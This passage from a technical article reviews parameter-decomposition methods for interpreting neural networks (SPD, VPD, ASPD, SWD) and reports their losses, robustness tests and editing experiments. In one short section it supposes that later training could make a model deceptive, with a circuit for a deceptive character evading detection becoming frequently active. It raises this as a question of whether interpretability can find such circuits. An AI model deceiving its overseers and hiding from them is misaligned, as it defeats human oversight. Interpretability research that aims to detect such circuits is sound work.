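Researchers test both methods on models whose correct parts are already known. The simplest is the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. This model uses column i of its weight matrix only when feature i is active, so each part should consist of one column with zeros everywhere else. When the matrix compresses five features into two dimensions, there should be five parts, but singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, gives at most two.

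The table shows how well the parts matched the true columns. The first number is the average cosine similarity between their directions, and the second is the length of the parts relative to the columns. Both are 1 for a perfect match.

| Toy model | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
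| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix in the middle | failed | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix in the middle | failed | 1.000, 1.031 |

APD found the right directions but made the parts 7% to 11% too short, much as an L1 penalty shrinks SAE features. SPD avoids most of this shrinkage because it penalizes the subcomponents' importances rather than their size. It also passed the test for feature splitting. In the smaller model with an identity matrix, SPD used only two of the 20 subcomponents available for that matrix, and those two added up to the identity.

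A harder test uses a model that computes x + ReLU(x) separately for 100 inputs with only 50 MLP neurons. APD found a part for each of the 100 functions, though some parts also included a little of a second function. In the MLP's first matrix, SPD also found 100 subcomponents, one per function. In the second matrix, which APD had split into about 100 parts, SPD found 50 subcomponents that the model needs together on almost every input, so they are effectively a single part of rank 50.

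Two methods with the same aims give different answers for such a small model, which is worrying. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because of a poor choice of k. SPD could give an answer similar to APD's if the importance penalty was too strong, but its reconstructions then became poor. While developing the next version, the researchers found that this splitting mostly disappeared once they stopped masks from going slightly below zero, which supports the single large part. The model may not be a very good test, though, since other researchers have argued that it probably doesn't compute in superposition.

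SPD also worked on a version of this model with its neurons spread over three layers, while APD worked poorly with more than two. But the results for the deeper models still depended on the random initialization.

### Masks that do the most damage

Random masks seldom produce the worst case. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unneeded each shift a logit by 0.1, half up and half down, so that they cancel. Random masks typically move the logit by only about 0.3, because most of the errors average out. But removing only the 50 that push the logit down would raise it by 5.

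This was a serious problem when Bushnaq and colleagues turned to a language model with 67 million parameters. After training with random masks alone, they could find masks that made the predictions worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore uses an optimizer that adjusts the values r_c to make the output as wrong as possible. The importances still limit what the optimizer can remove. It makes three adjustments per training step and keeps its masks from one batch of text to the next, because restarting for each batch would take too much computation.

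VPD also gives each matrix a leftover part

Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ

so the sum is exact by definition. The importance of Δ is always zero, which means that the model has to work without it.

The full loss has five terms:

L = ½ L_adv + ½ L_rand + β₃ L_imp + β₄ L_freq + β₅ L_Δ

L_adv and L_rand are the KL divergences from the original model's predictions with the most damaging masks and with random ones. For a batch of N tokens, the others are

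L_imp = (1/N) Σ_c s_c
L_freq = (1/N) Σ_c s_c log₂(1 + s_c)
L_Δ = the average squared entry of Δ

where s_c is the sum of g_c^p over all tokens in the batch. For the language model, β₃ was 0.0002, β₄ was 0.0001 and β₅ was 10 million. The last is so large because the average squared entry of Δ was only about 0.0000024 by the end.

The exponent p in the penalty falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. With p = 2, an importance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, so training can lower importances gradually. With p = 0.4, it adds 0.76, nearly as much as an importance of 1, so the penalty comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

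L_freq penalizes frequent use because a single rank-one subcomponent can combine two mechanisms. If one mechanism reads the direction (1, 0), another reads (0, 1), and both write the same direction, their sum is a rank-one subcomponent that reads (1, 1). Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in subcomponents that seemed to do one job when v_c · a was strongly positive and an unrelated job when it was strongly negative.

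L_imp does nothing to separate two mechanisms that matter on different tokens. If each matters on 100 tokens, one merged subcomponent has s = 200, and two separate ones have s = 100 each, for the same total. L_freq (before dividing by N) is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530, for the merged subcomponent and about 1,332 for the pair, so it favors splitting. The researchers also justify the logarithm theoretically, arguing that errors in a frequently used subcomponent affect more tokens, so describing it takes more precision. But they chose this form largely because it worked, and they don't claim it is the best one.

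VPD also differs from SPD in predicting the importances with one large transformer, which takes the activations from all layers and positions as input. Judging by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. In a transcoder, such a powerful encoder would raise the concern that it was performing the computation itself. That concern is smaller here because the importances only determine what the masks may remove, and the output has to stay the same when nothing is removed.

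VPD no longer needs a value for k, but it still needs a lot of tuning. Setting the penalty β₃ too high ruins the reconstruction, and setting it too low leaves too many subcomponents active. Both learning rates also need adjusting for each new model. VPD also takes a lot of compute. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by looking only for the parts that process chosen inputs and using one high-rank part for everything else.

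### Grouping subcomponents

Each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism may need several directions or several layers. In the toy models, researchers could see which subcomponents belonged together. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues group the subcomponents with an algorithm that minimizes another description length:

cost = Σᵢ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in group i, and sᵢ is now the number of tokens on which the model needs at least one of the group's subcomponents. The algorithm starts with every subcomponent in its own group. It then merges two groups at a time, usually choosing one of the few merges that lower the cost most, with some randomness to help it avoid getting stuck. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost.

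The constant α determines how often two subcomponents must occur together before they merge. If the model needs two subcomponents equally often, and q is the share of those tokens on which it needs both, merging pays when

α < (q / (1 − q)) × ½ log₂ k

With 10,000 groups, the two merge if q is above about 60% when α = 10, or above about 88% when α = 50. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because they found most subcomponents understandable on their own.

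The algorithm also compares subcomponents only at the same token position. This is a significant limitation for attention, where one subcomponent may act on an earlier token while the one it works with acts on the current token.

### Decomposing gradients

In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) look for directions in which changing the weights strongly affects the output on some inputs and hardly affects it on others. They don't split the weights themselves.

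For each input, the method picks another input at random and measures how far apart the model's two outputs are. It then computes the gradient G of this distance with respect to all the weights. Training learns pairs of directions a_c and b_c so that a few of them are enough to rebuild each gradient:

G ≈ Σ (a_c · G) b_c

with the sum covering only the pairs with the largest scores. This is much like an SAE trained on gradients instead of activations, with each b_c limited to a low rank to save computation.

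On the toy model with five features in two dimensions, the method found five directions that were almost parallel to the true ones. It rebuilt the gradients with an error of 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active together. The method doesn't require its directions to add up to the weights, and it learns only from the effects of tiny changes. In the toy model, moving the weights far enough along one direction switched off the matching feature. The researchers found this less straightforward in models whose loss changes in more complicated ways. SPD and VPD avoid the problem by removing subcomponents and checking the result.

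### Do mechanisms add up?

All versions of APD, SPD and VPD assume that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights. This isn't obvious, because layers act one after another. Suppose that mechanism A contributes A₁ to the first of two matrices and A₂ to the second, and B contributes B₁ and B₂. Leaving out nonlinearities, the two layers together compute

(A₂ + B₂)(A₁ + B₁) = A₂A₁ + B₂B₁ + A₂B₁ + B₂A₁

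The last two terms belong to neither mechanism. The decomposition works only if they are negligible or the nonlinearities filter out their effects.

This seems to hold in toy models. On the model with 100 functions and 50 neurons, Braun and colleagues removed a random half of the parts, keeping those for the active inputs, and the output barely changed. When the removed half included those parts, the error was much larger. In existing theories of how networks compute in superposition, mechanisms also add together in this way. Braun and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether mechanisms in real models do so.

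SPD also assumes that models use different mechanisms on different inputs. If two mechanisms always operate together, the importances can't separate them. In the toy model, for example, SPD shows that the rank-50 matrix acts as one map. But its 50 subcomponents could point in many different directions and still add up to the same matrix, so there is little point in interpreting them one by one.

A reply in Bushnaq and colleagues' online thread about VPD said that separating two circuits that are active very often should be possible in theory, because it would lower the training loss, but that it was unclear whether the current method could do it in practice. A commenter on their Alignment Forum post doubted that transformers are sparse enough to be explained this way, but would not be surprised if small ones were.

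### What rank does not measure

The frequency penalty addresses one way a rank-one subcomponent can be too complicated. Rank can also make a simple operation look complicated. Copying a vector of 1,000 numbers is about as simple as an operation can be, but it takes 1,000 subcomponents. Grouping can bring them back together, but the description length still includes every one.

Rank also depends on how the network's designers divided it into layers. If one model does a computation in one layer and another spreads the same computation over three, the second usually has a higher total rank, although the computation is no more complicated. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. They also point out that a short description of the weights in use is only a stand-in for a short description of what the model does with them.

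### How much robustness to demand

The example of 100 subcomponents that cancel also shows how the third requirement can be too strict. In a model with superposition, mechanisms that an input doesn't use still add small amounts of noise, which usually averages out. An optimizer with complete freedom could change the output by removing every unused mechanism except those whose noise is positive. The unused mechanisms would then all count as needed, even though the model is hardly using them.

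Bushnaq and colleagues therefore restrict the optimizer to the same values r_c for every text in a batch, both when they evaluate a decomposition and when they test circuits. In training, each place in the batch has its own values, which carry over from one text to the next. This should also make it hard for the optimizer to tailor the values to any one text.

Using rank-one subcomponents makes the test even stricter. If two unneeded subcomponents belong to the same part, it should be enough for the model to work without that whole part. But the optimizer can also remove one subcomponent and keep the other, which may cause an error that wouldn't occur if both were kept or both were removed. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters in practice.

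Even in a robust decomposition, removing a needed subcomponent may not change the output. Suppose two subcomponents do the same job and either is enough. If one has an importance of 1 and the other 0, every permitted mask leaves the output correct. The first counts as needed, but removing it alone wouldn't change the output, because the second would still be there.

The researchers have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest basing it on the changes people might want to make. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the subcomponents for biology and expect everything else to still work. This set is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and even if it did, the model would do worse only on that text. This standard is sensible for editing a model but harder to apply to explaining a whole model, since nobody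 knows in advance which combinations of parts will matter. Their language-model decomposition withstands about 20 steps of the optimizer's search reasonably well, but fails completely at 160.

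## Parameter decomposition in language models

In November 2025, Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs published *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, the first paper to apply parameter decomposition to transformers. They used SPD to find the induction heads in a toy transformer. These attention heads continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier in the text. They also applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, but did not test whether the result held under adversarial masks.

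Vigouroux and Sharkey also point out that Christensen and Riggs decomposed the model on isolated prompts, which leaves the subcomponents partly arbitrary because a few prompts use only some of the directions in a model's activations. For example, if every activation in the prompts has the form (a, 0), a subcomponent that reads along the direction (1, 0) and one that reads along (1, 5) behave identically. On a text with the activation (0, 1), the first reads 0 and the second reads 5, so removing the second could have unpredictable effects there.

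### A whole model in 10,000 parts

In spring 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They had trained it on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. They decomposed all the weights except the token embeddings. These 28 million weights form 24 matrices, with four for attention and two for the MLP in each layer.

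VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available and used about 10,000. On an average token, the model needs 205 of them. That is eight to nine per matrix, or about 1% of the 768 independent directions along which each matrix can act. The decomposition took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter as many as the model's training, but each token required much more computation.

The table shows how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents switched on. The leftover part Δ is always off, except in the original model.

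| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Those needed, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each result with the original model at an earlier stage of its training. The original model reached a loss of 2.84 after 27% of its training. Loss falls quickly at first and then very slowly, so a small difference near the end corresponds to a lot of computation. The last 18% of the training lowered the loss only from 2.72 to 2.71.

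On this measure, VPD recovers 8% to 27% with its masks on, while OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 recovered 10% despite replacing the activations at only one layer. The comparison is rough, because the percentage depends on how fast each model's loss was still falling late in training. The table also shows that subcomponents with an importance of zero still help slightly, since the loss is 2.84 when random fractions of them are left on and 2.94 when they are all removed.

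Adversarial masks are a much harsher test. An optimizer searched for the masks that did the most damage across a batch of 128 texts. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and the model could still write text that made some sense. The divergence rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25 after 160. Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps the model was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

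Bushnaq and colleagues say that their decomposition is less robust than they would like. They don't want complete robustness, since an unrestricted optimizer can exploit harmless noise, but they say that much more robustness should be possible. For example, the optimizer could concentrate on combinations of subcomponents that matter on other texts. Those are the combinations that matter when researchers join explanations of single texts into an account of the whole model, and it is unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for that.

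### Comparison with transcoders

The same researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on their model, replaced all four MLPs with them at once, and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder. This held whether they counted the parts in each module, the parts needed to rebuild each MLP's output, or the parameters in those parts.

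The comparison gives VPD two advantages. VPD learns to reproduce the model's predictions, which is what the test measures, while transcoders normally learn to reproduce each MLP's output. VPD also trained on about 26 times as many tokens as the transcoders.

To remove the first advantage, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the model's predictions, and VPD's clear lead disappeared. In one test, per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. However, the new transcoders worked well only under their training conditions. During training, some had received the model's real activations as input, while others had received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When these conditions were swapped, the per-layer transcoders raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between about 0.32 and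 0.42 throughout.

The researchers conclude that transcoders can learn to compensate for each other's errors instead of copying what each MLP does. This is a good reason to prefer VPD as an explanation, but it is a different advantage from needing fewer parts.

The researchers compared how readable the parts are with an intruder test. A language model sees several texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing scores 20%. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders and better than those of transcoders trained on predictions, but only when the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. This cutoff seems reasonable, because removing the subcomponents with such low importances raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. But features of random networks can also be readable, so a good score doesn't show that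 the subcomponents are the model's own parts.

### Do the parts stay the same?

If VPD finds parts that exist in the model, the number it finds shouldn't depend on how many subcomponents it is given. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens, and the sparsity and loss hardly changed. The transcoders used nearly all of their features whether they had 4,000 or 32,000. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, at least in this model.

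A second test is less convincing. The researchers compared smaller and larger versions of each method and counted the parts of the smaller version that had more than one close match in the larger one, which is a sign of splitting. This was true of 57% of the features in a per-layer transcoder but only 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents. However, VPD's runs don't agree closely, and the test can't detect splitting in a subcomponent that has no close match in the larger version.

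In VPD runs that differed only in their random start, a subcomponent's write direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 with its best match, and its read direction 0.52. Whole subcomponents averaged 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained subcomponents and 0.81 for features from ordinary per-layer transcoders. Transcoders trained on predictions scored about as low as VPD, so the training objective may be partly responsible.

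Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a model may have many equally faithful decompositions. This would weaken the hope that the method finds the unique "atoms" of a network's computation.

### How the model gets from "princess" to "her"

Attribution graphs can use subcomponents as nodes. Bushnaq and colleagues drew one for "The princess lost", which the model continues with "her" with a probability of 59%. The edge from subcomponent c′ to a later subcomponent c has the strength

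attr(c′ → c) = (∂a_c / ∂a_c′)* · a_c′ · g_c′

Here a is the value that a subcomponent reads from its input, and g is its causal importance. The asterisk means that the slope leaves out any path through a third subcomponent, so the edge measures only the direct effect. If c′ has a value of 3 and an importance of 1, and the slope is 0.5, the edge has a strength of 1.5.

Most prompts involve hundreds of subcomponents, so the researchers first learned new importances for this one prediction, again using random and adversarial masks. This left 150 subcomponents. The two strongest paths to "her" do different jobs:

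- **Gender:** Two subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "princess". The fourth layer's attention copies their signal to the position of "lost", where it favors "her". When the researchers removed the last subcomponent on this path from the full model, the top prediction changed to "his".
- **Grammar:** Subcomponents in the first layer's MLP respond to "lost" as a verb. They activate subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that favor pronouns in general.

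The query and key subcomponents on the gender path are active on nearly every token. The model therefore seems to attend to "princess" through a general previous-token mechanism rather than one specific to people.

When the researchers pruned without random or adversarial masks, only six subcomponents remained, almost exactly the ones on these two paths. They gave "her" a probability of 90%, higher than in the full model, and also worked on "The lady lost". But the six were much less robust than the set of 150 subcomponents. Four steps of adversarial search lowered the probability to below 0.05% with the six, but only to 44% with the 150. Many of the other 144 probably suppress competing predictions.

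The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents and shares 95 with the first graph. Its six-subcomponent version gives "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that the model predicts male pronouns by default and needs a specific signal to predict female ones.

Another prompt shows even more clearly how a small circuit can mislead. After `< u , v`, the model predicts a closing `>` with a probability of 55%. Removing a few subcomponents from the second layer's attention output at "v" cuts this to 1.5%. But with everything outside the pruned graph turned off, the same removal leaves the probability at almost 100%. Testing only the pruned circuit would therefore suggest that these subcomponents don't matter. Drori found similar failures in weight-sparse models, so the problem isn't specific to VPD.

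The graphs are only a partial explanation. The researchers followed two paths through the princess graph and didn't try to explain the rest. The edges are also slopes at a single input, so they don't show how subcomponents combine at a nonlinearity.

VPD also does not directly encourage sparse connections. It limits how many subcomponents a token needs, but a subcomponent could still interact with all the others. Subcomponents of an MLP's first matrix interact when they feed the same neurons on the same tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this overlap for every pair, on a scale where a subcomponent's overlap with itself is 1. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below 1. Many of the high scores came from subcomponents in the same group or from a few that interact with nearly all the others.

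This makes some sense, because a model that mixed up unrelated computations would make more mistakes. But the measure is crude and doesn't show whether an interaction affects the output. The second layer had many more interactions, which the researchers see as a sign that its decomposition may be faulty.

### Editing an emoticon

If each subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behavior. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Linking the colon to "o" wouldn't work, because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons. But the third layer's MLP has six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly anywhere else.

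They picked one of these, kept its read direction v and replaced its write direction u:

W′ = W − (u + αû)vᵀ

The edit changes the subcomponent's output from (v · x)u to −α(v · x)û, where û is the unit vector in the direction that raises the logit for "o" and α sets the strength of the edit. On emoticons v · x is negative, so the edited subcomponent adds a positive multiple of û. For example, if v · x is −2 and α is 3, it adds 6û.

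The manual edit made "o" more likely after the start of an emoticon, but it also changed other predictions. To judge these side effects, the researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small, low-rank change to a model's weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon, but larger ones on text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA's side effects were smaller on both.

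Manual editing may therefore be most useful when there is little training data. LoRA also relied on the decomposition in this experiment, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the training examples. They describe the experiment as preliminary and the task as cherry-picked, since few behaviors have subcomponents dedicated only to them.

### Tying weights to features in larger models

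When VPD's developers announced it, they considered it more or less ready for models that people care about. In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai reported in *Weights Read and Write Features* that VPD did badly on such models, and they proposed an alternative called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

ASPD pairs each rank-one part of a weight matrix with one feature of the residual stream. An encoder like the one in an SAE selects about 32 features per token, and each part is on exactly when its feature is active. The matrix's output is then approximately

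ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise. Training minimizes

‖y − ŷ‖² + ‖r − r̂‖²

where y is the matrix's real output, r is the residual stream and r̂ is the reconstruction from the features. The second term keeps the features meaningful, so that they can serve as labels for the parts. The first term checks the result directly at the matrix. VPD, by contrast, learns mainly from the model's final predictions, which may be dozens of layers away.

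Cao and colleagues tested one matrix from each of three models, including Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the scores on the intruder test, where guessing scores 0.20. The transcoder in the table uses the same direction to read the input and to decide whether a part is on. The last column shows VPD with ASPD's local error term added.

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD | VPD with local error |
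|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP input, GPT-2 small | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| MLP output, Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Attention output, Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

On Gemma 2 2B, VPD's parts were also redundant. The sets of tokens on which two randomly chosen parts were active overlapped by 44% on average, compared with 3% for ASPD. Cao and colleagues also tried to change a single feature in Qwen3-8B by removing the parts that affected it most. With ASPD, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts, while with VPD it was slightly less concentrated than with random parts.

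These results are a serious warning about using VPD on larger models, but they may not show VPD at its best. VPD usually needs tuning for each new model, but Cao and colleagues used the same settings for all three models, and trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. They were also testing a competitor to their own method. Finally, they applied VPD to one matrix at a time, while its good results come from decomposing a whole model together.

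However, they tried two changes that should have helped VPD. When they ignored importances below 0.1, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, VPD's scores on the larger models stayed near chance. Adjusting the penalty automatically during training didn't change their conclusions either. The problem may therefore lie partly in the method. A plausible cause is the long distance between one matrix and the final predictions.

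ASPD also drops two requirements that make parameter decomposition attractive. Its parts don't have to add up to the original matrix, and the inactive ones don't have to be removable in any combination. In tests by Cao and colleagues, both requirements had mixed effects on VPD and generally made the transcoder worse. Without these requirements, little prevents ASPD from splitting features or learning parts that the model doesn't have. It is closer to a transcoder for a single matrix, and Cao and colleagues treat transcoders as a special case of their approach.

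A case study on GPT-2 small gives some evidence that ASPD's parts are real. The study decomposed all 72 matrices into 442,368 parts and compared them with a circuit that other researchers had mapped in 2022. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". Early attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, a middle group uses this to steer later heads away from "John", and those later heads copy the other name.

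To find connections between parts, Cao and colleagues used the score

interaction(1, 2) = E[g₂g₁(v₁ · x₁)] × (u₁ · v₂)

The first factor in the score measures how strongly part 1 is active when part 2 is on, and the second is the virtual weight from part 1 to part 2. Because of the first factor, virtual weights that the model never uses don't count toward the score. Ameisen and colleagues had corrected virtual weights in a similar way.

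Two of the strongest inputs to a head in the middle group came from early heads that detect repetition, as the known circuit predicts. Removing one query part and one key part from the middle head largely eliminated the attention pattern it uses for this task. This adds detail to the known circuit, but finding parts for a circuit that people have already mapped is easier than discovering a new one. Some parts were also too broad, such as one that responds to any token after a name when the circuit needs to pick out the token after "John".

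### Decomposing only what one text needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (July 2026) keep more of VPD's approach but decompose only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen texts. Each training step uses a batch of these target texts and a batch of ordinary text. On the target texts, an optimizer can remove the leftover part Δ, so the subcomponents must reproduce the model's predictions without it. On ordinary text, Δ always stays on. The importance penalty covers both batches but exempts Δ, so any mechanism used only on ordinary text ends up in Δ. The ordinary text also discourages the arbitrary read directions that can result from training on a few prompts.

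They first tried this on the four-layer model with two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd". The method found 77 subcomponents, 69 of which closely matched those it found when given only one of the prompts.

A broader target was CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The method found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. A model built from these alone predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and the model often defaulted to predicting a single word, such as "the" in English text.

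In a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its embeddings, the method found 248 subcomponents when the targets were the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Removing the subcomponents specific to these prompts erased both completions and barely affected other text. The researchers then chose two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the write directions within each pair. The model now completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while most of its other predictions hardly changed.

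This is strong evidence that the subcomponents do what they appear to do, because training doesn't optimize for such swaps. But Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, and they expect general knowledge to be harder to edit than a short memorized phrase. If a model has two mechanisms for the same task, the method might also find only one and leave the other in Δ.

### Circuits that are very common or very rare

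One reader of the VPD announcement worried that the method depends on each part mattering on only a few tokens, when the most important circuits might be useful much more often. For example, a circuit for playing a deceptive character who tries not to get caught might matter on about one token in 10,000 during a model's initial training. If later training made the model itself deceptive, the same circuit might be active far more often.

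According to the reply, VPD can find parts that matter on almost every token. In the four-layer model, the general mechanism for attending to recent tokens consists mainly of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which matter on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens, respectively. Separating several circuits that are all active on nearly every token is harder.

VPD may miss very rare circuits. A circuit that matters on one token in 10,000 would come up about 1.3 million times in its 13 billion training tokens, which is probably enough to learn from. One that matters on one token in 10 million would come up only about 1,300 times, and leaving it out would hardly affect the average loss. Targeted decomposition could make such a circuit much easier to find, but only for someone who already has texts on which it is active.

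## Reading connections directly from trained weights

Parameter decomposition stays close to a model's own weights, but learning which parts are needed for each text takes a great deal of training. In August 2026, Yan and colleagues introduced Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD), which skips that step. It splits each weight matrix once into paths that are the same for every text, with the aim of giving each path few connections at either end.

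### Splitting a matrix into two sparse ones

SWD approximates a weight matrix W by a product AB, where A and B both contain many zeros. This adds a row of new units between the two factors. Unit i takes the dot product of the input h with column i of A to get a value zᵢ, then adds zᵢ times row i of B to the output. Each unit is therefore a rank-one piece of the matrix, like a subcomponent in VPD. Each nonzero entry of A or B is an edge.

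Take a matrix with four inputs and four outputs, where each row lists the weights from one input:

| | output 1 | output 2 | output 3 | output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| input 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| input 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| input 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Two units reproduce the matrix exactly. One reads inputs 1, 2 and 3 with weights 1, 1 and 2, and writes (1, 2, 1, 0). The other reads inputs 3 and 4 with weights 1 and 2, and writes (0, 0, 1, 3). For the input (1, 0, 1, 0), the units have values 3 and 1, so the output is 3 × (1, 2, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 3) = (3, 6, 4, 3), the same as with the original matrix. The factors have 10 nonzero entries, compared with 12 in the matrix. The saving grows with size, since a unit with 100 read edges and 100 write edges can account for 10,000 weights with only 200 entries.

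Real matrices don't split this neatly, so SWD looks for a good approximation within a budget of K nonzero entries:

minimize E‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together

The average E runs over activations h from a small sample of text, called calibration data. An error in a weight therefore counts for more if its input is usually large. If one input is typically around 10 and another around 0.1, an error in the first input's weight adds 10,000 times as much to the objective as the same error in the second's.

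Finding the best pair of factors, A and B, is computationally intractable, so Yan and colleagues use a heuristic from work on compressing models. It improves A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and repeats this for 40 rounds on GPT-2. Each improvement alternates between a least-squares fit and a step that keeps only the largest entries. A correction term carries the discarded part into the next fit. Finally, the heuristic freezes the positions of the zeros and refits the remaining values in one factor.

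### Tests on single matrices

In the main experiments, the researchers replaced one MLP matrix at a time in GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. They compared their replacements with transcoders and a version of VPD. The original VPD is trained to reproduce the model's predictions, but on GPT-2 it did not come close enough to the model's loss even after 1.6 billion tokens, so the researchers trained it to reproduce the matrix's output instead.

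The table shows how much text each method used. Every replacement listed changes the model's loss by less than 0.002.

| Model | SWD | Transcoders | Modified VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 tokens | 2.0 million | 4.2 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 tokens | 25 million | 17 million |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 tokens | 67 to 134 million | 200 million |

These figures count text, not computation, but the difference is still very large.

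To find circuits, Yan and colleagues ranked the units by a gradient estimate of their effect on a task. They used four tasks: picking a year later than a given one, completing a sentence with the right name, filling in Python documentation, and choosing "he" or "she". The Qwen models did only the last three. The task score is the average logit of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones. Two measures then compare the score with and without the top-ranked units, using mean ablation:

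sufficiency = (score with only the circuit's units) / (score with all units)
necessity = (score with all units) − (score without the circuit's units)

For the same sufficiency or necessity, SWD generally needed far fewer edges than the other methods. In a variant of the GPT-2 test that used zero ablation, keeping the full score on the year task took 12,303 edges with SWD and 184,320 with a transcoder. The transcoder total is exactly 48 features with 3,840 weights each. The SWD units in this test have 768 edges on average, so 12,303 edges would be about 16 units. SWD therefore seems to need about a third as many units, and each has about a fifth as many edges because of the sparsity the researchers imposed.

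The sufficiency measure is also lenient because, unlike the faithfulness score described earlier, it doesn't subtract the model's performance with an empty circuit. If the replaced matrix hardly matters for a task, the other 47 matrices are enough for an empty circuit to score close to 1. In one test, 3 of 768 units gave a sufficiency of 0.96 on the documentation task. This may reflect the layer's small role more than the importance of those three units, so necessity is more informative here.

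Transcoders also normally replace a whole MLP rather than a single matrix. When the methods replaced a whole MLP in GPT-2, the results were more mixed. SWD often needed fewer edges to reach the same level of necessity, but the transcoder was competitive on sufficiency and on the number of units.

### Exact factorings as controls

Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces, so the advantage might come from splitting and not from sparsity. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix exactly. Its read directions are perpendicular to each other, as are its write directions, and it orders the pieces by how strongly they act. NaNA, another 2026 method, applies SVD to MLP weights and finds that a few pieces can recover a model's prediction of a chosen token. But the pieces are dense. In GPT-2's MLP output matrix, each of the 768 pieces has all 3,840 possible edges.

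Yan and colleagues compared SWD with SVD and with a second exact factoring, in which B is a random rotation and A is whatever makes the product equal W. Both needed more edges than SWD to reach the same sufficiency or necessity, which is nearly inevitable because each of their units has 2.5 to 5 times as many edges as an SWD unit. Counting units is a fairer test of whether SWD finds better units, and SWD still needed fewer in most cases. On the name task, however, both dense factorings were competitive with SWD. A random rotation is unrelated to how the model works, so a small circuit on that task is weak evidence that its units are meaningful.

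SWD also works without text if the objective is ‖W − AB‖², which treats all inputs alike. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this version had a relative weight error of 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the calibrated version. But the calibrated version predicted text better because its errors fell on inputs that are rarely large. The text-free version needs only the weights at each step, so it could be useful for following a model through training, though the researchers haven't tried this.

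### Replacing all of GPT-2's matrices

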